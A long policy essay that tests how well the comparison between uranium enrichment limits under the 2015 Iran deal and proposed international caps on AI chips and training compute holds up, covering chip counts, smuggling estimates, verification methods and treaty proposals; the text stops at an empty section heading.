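# Where the comparison between uranium enrichment and AI computing breaks down

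## Enrichment limits and the proposals that apply them to AI

Uranium enrichment raises the share of one isotope, uranium-235. Nuclear power stations need fuel with slightly more uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, while a uranium bomb needs metal that is almost entirely uranium-235. The same machines can make both. For decades, governments have therefore looked for ways to let a country enrich uranium for electricity while keeping it well short of being able to build a weapon, usually by limiting its machines, the purity of what it makes and the amount it may keep. The best-known example is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action.

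Researchers who want to cap AI development have borrowed the idea of enrichment limits. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, which are expensive, hard to make and possible to count. Several proposals would restrict those processors, or the amount of computation anyone may use to train a model, much as the Iran deal restricted centrifuges. Whether such a cap would work for AI as it did for uranium depends on how closely training resembles enrichment.

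### From ore to reactor fuel and bombs

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so to separate them, enrichment plants rely on uranium-238 atoms being about one percent heavier.

A mill processes mined uranium ore into a concentrated powder called yellowcake, and a chemical plant converts the powder into uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when warmed. Operators feed the gas into a centrifuge, a tall, thin cylinder that spins so fast that the heavier molecules move towards its wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One pipe draws off this richer gas and another draws off the poorer gas.

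A single centrifuge changes the share of uranium-235 very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage sends its richer gas on to the next stage and its poorer gas back to the previous one. The number of stages determines how pure the product can get, and the number of machines running in parallel determines how much is produced.

Fuel for most power reactors is 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more) as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

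These percentages mislead anyone who reads them as distances. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which seven are uranium-235. To reach 4 percent, the plant must remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238, supposing that it loses none of the seven. To go from there to 90 percent, it must remove only about 167 more. A country with a store of reactor fuel has already done most of the work towards weapons-grade uranium, which is why negotiators care about the storeroom as well as the machines. (Separative work, the standard measure of how much isotope separation a plant has achieved, puts an exact figure on the effort.)

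James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, also starts his account of bomb-making with fissile material. A builder first needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and Iran took the uranium route.

### What Iran accepted in 2015

Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed before the deal and agreed to keep 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium during the first ten years. For fifteen years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kg at that level, measured as uranium hexafluoride. The negotiators judged the limits by breakout time, the minimum time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. All three limits lengthen it, because fewer centrifuges enrich more slowly, a lower enrichment level leaves more separation to do, and a smaller stockpile provides less enriched uranium to start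 from. The Arms Control Association (2024), a research group in Washington, estimates that breakout time was two to three months in the lead-up to the negotiations and about twelve months under the deal.

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, just over two years after the limits took effect, and Iran began exceeding them one by one in 2019. By early 2024, the Arms Control Association estimated that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about a week and for five or six in a month. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. Britain, France and Germany brought back United Nations sanctions that September, and in October Iran declared that the deal's restrictions no longer applied to it.

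### How developers make an AI model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data, much of it text and images from the internet, is the raw material. Algorithms are the procedures for processing the data, and compute carries them out. Skilled people combine the three inputs.

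The compute comes from AI chips, which are data-centre processors designed for the arithmetic that AI requires. To add up different kinds of chips, analysts often convert them into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Developers use fast links to connect thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on a single task.

A model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, the cluster processes an enormous body of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model's outputs come closer to the patterns in the data. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform, and the total for one model is its training compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI,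 an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives figures of about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for its successor GPT-4, ten thousand times as much.

Developers usually follow the main training run with smaller rounds of further training, known as fine-tuning. They then run the model to get answers from it, which is called inference. Inference takes far less computing than training, and a company can run many copies of the model at once. Training produces a file of weights, which its owner can copy like any other file. The chips are free for the next job as soon as the run ends.

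### Is a chip uranium or a centrifuge?

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the two processes in a diagram. On the nuclear side, miners produce yellowcake from ore, and enrichment turns the yellowcake into low- or highly-enriched uranium. On the AI side, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on the chips yields a model below or above some level of capability. Each chain contains a physical input that is difficult to produce and governments could regulate. Read literally, the diagram matches chips to yellowcake.

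In a footnote on the same page, Sastry and colleagues retract much of this. They concede that the chip does the processing and data is what it processes. An individual chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

Hatz's (2025) review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, counts "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues among the nuclear-inspired proposals. The strategy gives chips yet another place in the comparison by modeling their controls on those for fissile material, the explosive material in a bomb. Governments would reliably know where every high-end chip is, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors.

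So the same chip has been compared to yellowcake, bomb material and a centrifuge. The choice of comparison matters in practice because inspectors control materials and machines differently.

Inspectors verify nuclear material through accountancy. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how a state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors visit the declared sites to take measurements, check the layout and keep watch. This works because uranium that enters a plant must either leave as product or waste or still be inside, and a shortfall of a given number of kilograms is a definite fraction of the amount needed for a bomb. Inspectors can also measure a sample's enrichment level without relying on the owner's word.

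Counting centrifuges does not show how much uranium they have already enriched, and negotiators care more about how much they could enrich in the future. The Iran deal therefore limited capacity by restricting the number, type and arrangement of centrifuges. Chips are like centrifuges in that they can be reused. Yellowcake is used up in making the product, but a chip that has finished training one model can immediately start training another. A quantity of missing uranium is a fixed fraction of what a bomb requires, but the importance of missing chips depends on how long they go unnoticed, because they can keep working. If 10,000 chips can train a certain model in three months, 1,000 of them can train it in two and a half years, assuming the smaller group is equally efficient.

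Counting is still useful if chips are compared to enrichment machines rather than to uranium. Nobody can limit machines without first finding them, and the serial numbers and registries used to account for uranium would work for chips too. But even a complete register, with every chip in its declared place, would not show what the chips were computing. Sastry and colleagues use both comparisons. They describe many of the controls on nuclear material as forms of "accounting", and a few lines later name enrichment capacity as the key determinant of breakout time.

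Comparing chips to centrifuges rather than fissile material also leaves a place for the trained model as a product. If chips are the fissile material, the model has to be the bomb, and a government that has secured the chips has secured what matters. If chips are centrifuges, the model's weights correspond to the enriched uranium, and the Iran deal limited centrifuges and enriched uranium separately. The comparison then consists of four pairs.

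| Uranium side | AI side | What they have in common | What the Iran deal did on the uranium side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | AI chip | A machine that does the work and can do it again | Cut installed machines to 6,104 |
| Cascade | Cluster | Many machines joined for a job that none could do alone | Held the enriching machines to set cascades at one site |
| Separative work | Training compute | The total work done, whichever machines did it | No direct cap; the number and type of machines set the pace |
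| Enriched stockpile | Model weights | What remains when the work is over | Capped the stock at 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent |

The table has no separate row for the 3.67 percent ceiling. The drawing by Sastry and colleagues pairs the enrichment level with a model's capability, but a laboratory can measure the percentage of uranium-235 in a sample, and nobody has a comparable instrument for capability. Belfield points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it. Regulators have therefore used training compute as a stand-in. An AI agreement would also have to use the quantity in the third row, which the Iran deal never capped directly, as its enrichment ceiling.

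Sastry and colleagues also point out that chips emit no radiation, so the border detectors that catch uranium would miss them. Many nuclear inspections would not work on chips either, because they match radioactive emissions to the known properties of uranium and plutonium. Sastry and colleagues find no nuclear parallel to the publication of model weights. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, whereas published weights let a moderately skilled person skip the expensive training. Chips are easier to control at the source, however. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls among countries, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

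### Three plans built on the comparison

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the paper by Sastry and colleagues, designs an AI counterpart to each institution of nuclear control. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, inspect, and spread the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would imitate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids its members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states outside the IAEA's inspection system. Members of the chips agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not comply with the new agency's standards.

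The plan uses chips as leverage to control training runs. "Analogously to centrifuge enrichment", Belfield writes, inspectors could monitor the run itself. At first developers would only have to notify their government of very large runs; later they might need approval. Belfield reports 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny and expects governments to raise it over time, so that it covers only a few of the largest systems. Chips provide leverage because they go out of date within a few years, so a state cannot stockpile them and then leave the agreement, whereas uranium-235 keeps for hundreds of millions of years. Belfield also says the case for the scheme would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let developers do without giant clusters.

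*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt, whereas Belfield proposes supervision. The draft treaty, published in November 2025, would stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, possibly for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council and recruit as many other states as they could by offering benefits or threatening sanctions.

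The cap on training a model would be 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. To enforce this, the coalition would trace existing chips through supply records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

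The limit is a hundred times lower than the threshold that Belfield reports. It is also lower than the compute used to train models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. They justify the low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Unlike its nuclear precedent, the plan would cap only future production, so people could go on using models that already exist. Scher and colleagues concede that if someone had already trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means.

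Their treaty also restricts research, because a fixed cap on FLOP would become less restrictive every year. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a third each year. After four years at that pace, a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what once took 81 times as much. The closest parallel in the Iran deal was its restriction on testing advanced centrifuges. But better centrifuges still have to be built and installed, whereas a better algorithm makes every existing chip more productive.

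Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that breakout time, a term they borrow from nuclear policy, may be too short for anyone to intervene as long as the chips exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the looser arrangement because it preserves the safe uses of existing AI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, published the newer and more optimistic Plan A in July 2026. Plan A is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States makes good decisions up to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as a co-author, outlines it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move them into licensed data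 centres, or "whitesites", where each side can audit the other. The group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a cheater training in secret on the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Plan A sets a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together, rather than a fixed cap. Companies go on training and selling models under it. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the best human experts and use those systems to work on the safety of stronger ones, with superintelligence following in 2040. Alexander says the schedule cannot be much longer because arms agreements end. He notes that the one with Iran "barely made it two years", so the signatories should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

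*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines what happens if the deal ends early. It compares the chips that accumulate during a slowdown to dry tinder, because if the deal collapsed, they could feed much faster progress than the world would have seen without it. Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the United States would build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. The Iran deal left a milder version of the same problem, since Iran put its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage and could bring machines back into service once the deal had failed. Both problems arise because chips and centrifuges are not used up when they run.

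### Doubts about the nuclear comparison

Critics have mostly addressed the broader comparison between AI and nuclear weapons rather than enrichment in particular. Klyman and Piliero, in an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), find the two "more different than alike". But they accept the similarity on which the enrichment comparison rests, that both technologies need finite physical inputs. Nuclear weapons need centrifuges or reprocessed reactor fuel, and AI needs chips. Hatz collects the objections that Klyman and Piliero share with other sceptics. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Private companies play a leading part in AI. Software is hard to detect, AI develops quickly and unpredictably, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is.

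Belfield responds to the objection that AI is intangible. He accepts that this may be true of the trained model, but says that producing the model takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can watch. This is a fair reply. It supports the comparison in the rows for machines, joined machines and work done, but not in the row for the product.

Hatz defends the comparison differently in her own review. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and selected 43. She sorts them into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Her main finding is that most of the value of nuclear history lies in its concepts, warnings and precedents, rather than in policies to copy. Concepts such as deterrence help describe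 how rivals behave. One warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which by one account in her review the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to cement American dominance. Bold proposals are also easier to discuss because statesmen once discussed proposals just as bold. These uses require only a loose resemblance between the two fields, and a difference between them can itself be the lesson.

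However, Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so writers who think the comparison useless had little chance of getting into the sample, and she cites several of them only as critics. More importantly, her defence covers less than the proposals need. She says that transferring a policy directly would require a close similarity. A ceiling on FLOP, a maximum number of unmonitored chips and a calculated breakout time are direct transfers, so they depend on how closely the two sides of each of the four pairs match.

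## Counting the machines: centrifuges and chips

Iran's centrifuges were easy to count. Before the 2015 deal, most were a single model, the IR-1, housed in two plants at Natanz and Fordow. The government owned them all and used them only to enrich uranium, and inspectors could check the number by walking along the rows. A limit on AI chips would have to cover millions of chips of many designs, most of which private companies own and use for ordinary business.

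### The world's stock of chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that works from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the computing capacity of the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100s by January 2026. Epoch AI's later study of smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), implies a higher figure of about 22 million at the end of 2025, since it equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3 percent of the world total.

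Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled during 2025. It also finds that the capacity makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses Epoch's unit. If shipments kept to the trend, another 22 million would have followed by the end of September 2026, doubling the stock in nine months. Shipments of Google's own chips, called TPUs, did keep to the trend. They came to 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments from Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, at 2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

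All these figures are uncertain. The 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Epoch AI covers only the five largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), counts chips on delivery whether or not anyone has installed them, and doesn't subtract retired chips. Governments could get much better counts by demanding the makers' sales records. Still, the Iran deal set an exact limit on the number of centrifuges, while the best outside count of AI chips could be off by several million.

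Ownership of AI chips is much more concentrated than their number suggests. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024. According to customs records, 72 percent of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An agreement between those two governments would therefore cover about four-fifths of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the biggest AI supercomputers contain more than 100,000 chips each, over five times as many machines as Iran had centrifuges.

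### One unit for many kinds of chip

Several generations of chip are in use at once. Nvidia's H100, from the Hopper generation, came out in late 2022 and took over from the A100 during 2023. The next generation, Blackwell, took over in 2025, and its successor, Rubin, began shipping in 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the B300, a Blackwell chip, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have their own product lines, and Epoch's database of AI hardware lists more than 180 processors.

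Counting units would miss most of what changes from one generation to the next. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 percent, while their total computing capacity rose by about 100 percent because the newer chips were faster.

The H100-equivalent corrects for this. Epoch takes the peak number of 8-bit operations (calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits) a chip can perform each second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch uses 8-bit operations because leading developers now widely use them for both training and inference. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

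The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would allow a person to keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The table applies the method to five chips and shows how many of each that limit would allow.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips within a limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (made for the Chinese market) | 0.15 | more than 100 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.3 | 50 |
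| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 16 |
| Google TPU, seventh generation | 2.3 | 6 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 6 |

The first row shows the problem. Epoch calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it uses the specifications on paper, and a chip can only calculate as fast as its memory supplies the numbers. Suppose eight H100s run a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes in total. For every token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces for one user, the chips normally have to read all 140 gigabytes from memory. Together they can read about 27,000 gigabytes a second, so that user gets at most about 190 tokens a second. Each token takes only about 140 billion operations, so the chips use well under one percent of their arithmetic speed. Engineers recover much of the loss by serving many users at once, because the chips can then read the weights once for all of them, but each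 user's conversation also takes up memory.

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export controls. It has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but more and faster memory. China imported almost $18 billion worth, which Epoch converts to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent, while in a smuggling case in the same study, 5,600 actual H100s were valued at $25,000 each. Chinese buyers had few legal alternatives, which must explain some of the difference. They were probably also paying for memory, which H100-equivalents don't measure.

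The gap is growing across the whole industry. Epoch now publishes an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Only the smaller increase would have counted toward a ceiling set in H100-equivalents.

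Unlike an AI chip, a centrifuge has one job, so its separative work per year fully measures what it can contribute, and two machines with the same rating are interchangeable under a limit. The Iran deal restricted the type of machine as well as the number, because a newer model could do several times the work of an IR-1. An AI agreement could also restrict types, or it could set separate limits on chips' arithmetic, memory and links. Either would be workable, but negotiators would have to revise the list with each new generation, and designers would have a reason to build whatever chips the list underrated.

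### Who makes the machines

Chips are easier to control at the factory than centrifuges. Sastry and colleagues point out that every sensitive nuclear good has at least six manufacturers, while single companies control some steps in chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips in 2020. Nvidia's share of new AI computing capacity has slipped to about two-thirds as Google and Amazon have designed their own chips, but TSMC manufactures for all three.

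Iran, by contrast, built its own centrifuges. The deal therefore called for inspectors to monitor the production of rotors and bellows, the critical moving parts, with cameras and seals for twenty years. After Iran withdrew its cooperation in 2021, the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges the country had made. A chip agreement would have far fewer production sites to monitor at the start. Nobody has yet built an advanced chip factory in secret, and the companies that run the existing ones keep detailed records of what they sell.

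### Can governments keep chips out of anyone's hands?

A good is excludable if its owner can stop other people from using it. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are highly excludable, because whoever has the chip can cut off everyone else. Chips are also rival, since a chip that is busy with one person's calculation cannot do another's. Data and algorithms have neither property once someone has published them.

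AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has "no equivalent excludable input". The essay treats nuclear control as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. In the nuclear case, that is plutonium and enriched uranium. The nearest thing in AI is the chip, but the essay argues that chips can't play the same role because smugglers already get them to China and the lead of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary. Better algorithms could make controlling chips even less effective.

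The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Sastry and colleagues mainly describe what a chip's owner can do with it, while the essay is about whether a group of countries can deny chips to another country. Owners can clearly exclude people, but whether countries can is an empirical question, and there is now a good deal of evidence on it.

Epoch's study estimates chip smuggling in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted by the end of 2025, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second starts from the Chinese black market, where reporters have found dozens of dealers, and multiplies the number of dealers by the volume each one sells. The first method gives a central estimate of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000,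 with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch assumes about a quarter, based on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two cases make up most of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through another company, with most going on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites in a way that closely resembles how inspectors account for uranium, and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors, a shortfall of more than a third. Neither allegation has been proven in court, and Megaspeed's missing chips may have an innocent explanation.

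The smuggling only partly undermines the idea that governments can control chips. Smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's stock and about a third of China's, so the American controls have done badly at keeping the best chips out of China. But they have left China with about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity and made it pay more for much of that. The essay also judges chip controls by a standard that nuclear controls did not meet. Uranium ore is common, and Iran mined some of its own. Enriched uranium is scarce because enriching it is hard, and Iran learned to do it with centrifuge designs and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Nuclear controls delayed Iran for years even though they never stopped all smuggling.

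The essay's second point, that the lead of a few firms will not last, is harder to judge. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3 percent of the total from the five largest designers. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China at 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Within China, though, Epoch AI finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing capacity, at least by rated speed. China is still far from replacing the chips it cannot buy, but it no longer depends on Nvidia for most of the computing capacity it adds.

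US policy has also moved back and forth. The United States restricted advanced chips in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and in April 2025 required licences for the H20 as well. It lifted the H20 restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for chips of the H200 class, a version of the H100 with more memory, case by case instead of presuming refusal. It attached conditions, including tests by an independent laboratory in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Selling on conditions is still a form of control, so the change does not support the essay's claim that control over chips is missing. It does show that commercial pressure can lead a government to loosen controls that it has the technical means to keep.

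Chips rented abroad are the most awkward case for any count by country, and uranium presents no such problem. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in data centres abroad, and Epoch's smuggling figures do not include these chips. Electricity companies also buy enrichment abroad, but the uranium has to cross the border in steel cylinders, in both directions. A company that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia can bring the model home over the internet. A register of chips by location would show where the training took place but not which company was responsible for it.

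### Finding machines that nobody declared

Uranium's radioactivity matters less to this comparison than it seems, because a new centrifuge is no more radioactive than a new chip. Once operators have fed uranium into a centrifuge, it carries traces, and inspectors can find tiny particles by wiping surfaces, sometimes long after the machines have gone. A chip keeps no comparable trace of the computations it has run.

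Electricity use, however, makes hidden AI chips easier to detect than hidden centrifuges. Gas centrifuges use so little power that a small secret plant hardly stands out, and Iran built its Fordow plant inside a mountain. AI chips use a lot of power. The 15 million H100-equivalents in the January 2026 estimate needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. A data centre draws about double the rating of its chips once cooling and other equipment are included. At that rate, a hidden store of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 130 megawatts.

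Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering review of 20 ways to monitor or restrict chips, rates power monitoring as ready to use for coarse detection. Infrared images can also detect the heat from an undeclared site. It is harder to tell what a site is for, because climate simulations and financial models also use a great deal of power. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm. Sastry and colleagues add that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant.

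Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to map 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Small holdings are harder to spot. One dealer in smuggled chips told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and a few hundred chips use no more power than a modest office building. Some AI models can even run on phones, laptops and gaming machines.

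### What a frozen fleet is worth

Under a cap on the number of machines, a fleet of centrifuges ages differently from a fleet of chips. The share of uranium-235 that a bomb needs does not change, so 5,060 IR-1s could do the same work in the tenth year of the Iran deal as in the first if Iran replaced the ones that broke. IR-1s broke often, and the deal let Iran replace them with machines it had in storage.

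Chips wear out too, though experts disagree about how many years they last. At present, it matters more that newer chips overtake them. Epoch AI finds that an Nvidia chip generation tends to make up less than half of the company's cumulative computing capacity about four years after its introduction. A country that held 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the start of 2025 and bought no more chips would have held about 3 percent by the end of the year.

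That loss happens only because other people keep buying chips, so a ceiling that applied to everyone would stop it. If only some countries froze their fleets, they would fall behind quickly and want to leave the agreement. Under a universal freeze, the old chips would instead gain value as algorithms improved, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well.

### Plan A's ninety-nine percent

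Plan A expresses confidence that the United States and China could find nearly all of the world's AI chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that about 99 percent of the computing capacity relevant to AI sits in large data centres that the two countries could declare. That figure is close to Plan A's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

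The figure is plausible because five companies hold most of the stock and have no reason to hide it. Smuggling is the obvious objection. Epoch's estimates of the chips smuggled to China work out to 1 to 7 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which could be several times the share that Plan A leaves unaccounted for. But those chips are missing only from American records. The Chinese government could find many of them, and under Plan A it would have agreed to. The figure therefore depends on China being willing to search its black market, and on the two governments being able to tell whether it had.

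To say that 99 percent of the chips are in declared sites, someone must also know the total to within about one percent. Epoch's public estimates are much less precise than that. The makers' records might be precise enough for chips from TSMC's factories, where each unit has a buyer and a serial number. Huawei's output would be harder to check from outside, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as data centres.

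Growth in the world's stock of chips would help with those that have already disappeared by making them a smaller share of the total. If the stock did double between the end of 2025 and September 2026, the 660,000 smuggled chips went from 3 percent of it to about 1.5 percent, even though none were found. Each further doubling halves the share again, as long as new chips are registered when they leave the factory. A strict freeze on production would stop that dilution. What a cheater could do with the last one percent depends on how long he has to use the chips and whether he can connect them.

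## Joining the machines: cascades and clusters

A single centrifuge cannot enrich uranium to any useful level, and a single AI chip would need many lifetimes to train a large model. Both kinds of machine have to work in connected groups, so a government can limit the connections as well as the number of machines. The Iran deal limited both. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would do the same for chips. It would limit how many chips anyone may connect without inspection, and it might also cap the speed of the links between them.

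### Why centrifuges work in cascades

Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 18 percent at each stage of a cascade. Natural uranium goes in at 0.71 percent uranium-235 and comes out of the first stage at about 0.84 percent, which is little use for a reactor or a bomb. The next stage takes it to about 0.99 percent. The gains multiply, so ten stages reach roughly 3.6 percent, enough for reactor fuel, and about 43 reach 90 percent.

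An IR-1 processes very little gas, so most stages have many machines side by side. Engineers put the most machines at the stage where fresh uranium enters and fewer at each later stage, because less gas remains as the plant removes uranium-238. Iran's standard cascade had 164 machines in fifteen stages, ten to enrich the gas and five to recover uranium-235 from the leftovers.

The layout of a cascade limits the purity of its product, however long it runs. A ten-stage cascade makes ten times as much reactor fuel in ten years as in one, but none of it is weapons-grade. The Iran deal used this limit by keeping the working machines at Natanz in their existing cascades and having Iran remove pipework along with the surplus machines.

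### How a cluster divides the work

An H100 can perform up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and training typically achieves about 30 percent of a chip's rated speed. At that rate, one H100 would need about 2,100 years to do the computation that went into GPT-4. It would also run out of memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chip stores several other numbers alongside each one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, enough for a model of about five billion weights.

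Engineers divide the work in several ways and usually combine them. They can split the data, so that each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different text. After every batch, the groups average the changes they calculated for the weights, and each applies the result to its copy. Engineers can also split the model by its layers, the successive steps through which it processes text. One group of chips computes the first few layers and passes its results to the group handling the next few. They can also split individual calculations within a layer, with each chip multiplying part of a large table of numbers. This requires the fastest links between chips, so engineers normally keep it within a server or a rack.

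Chips in a conventional training run update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) includes a calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers updated its 671 billion weights about 235,000 times. Over a typical home internet connection, which uploads at about 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take eight days and the whole run 5,000 years. In data centres, each chip typically has a link of about 400 gigabits a second to other servers, and much faster links within its own server.

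Unconnected chips cannot train a large model, just as unconnected centrifuges cannot make reactor fuel. But a cluster has no equivalent of a cascade's number of stages. A smaller cluster can produce the same model by running for longer, as long as the model fits in its memory. Limiting the size of a cluster therefore slows training, whereas limiting the length of a cascade also restricts what it can make.

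### Changing what the machines do

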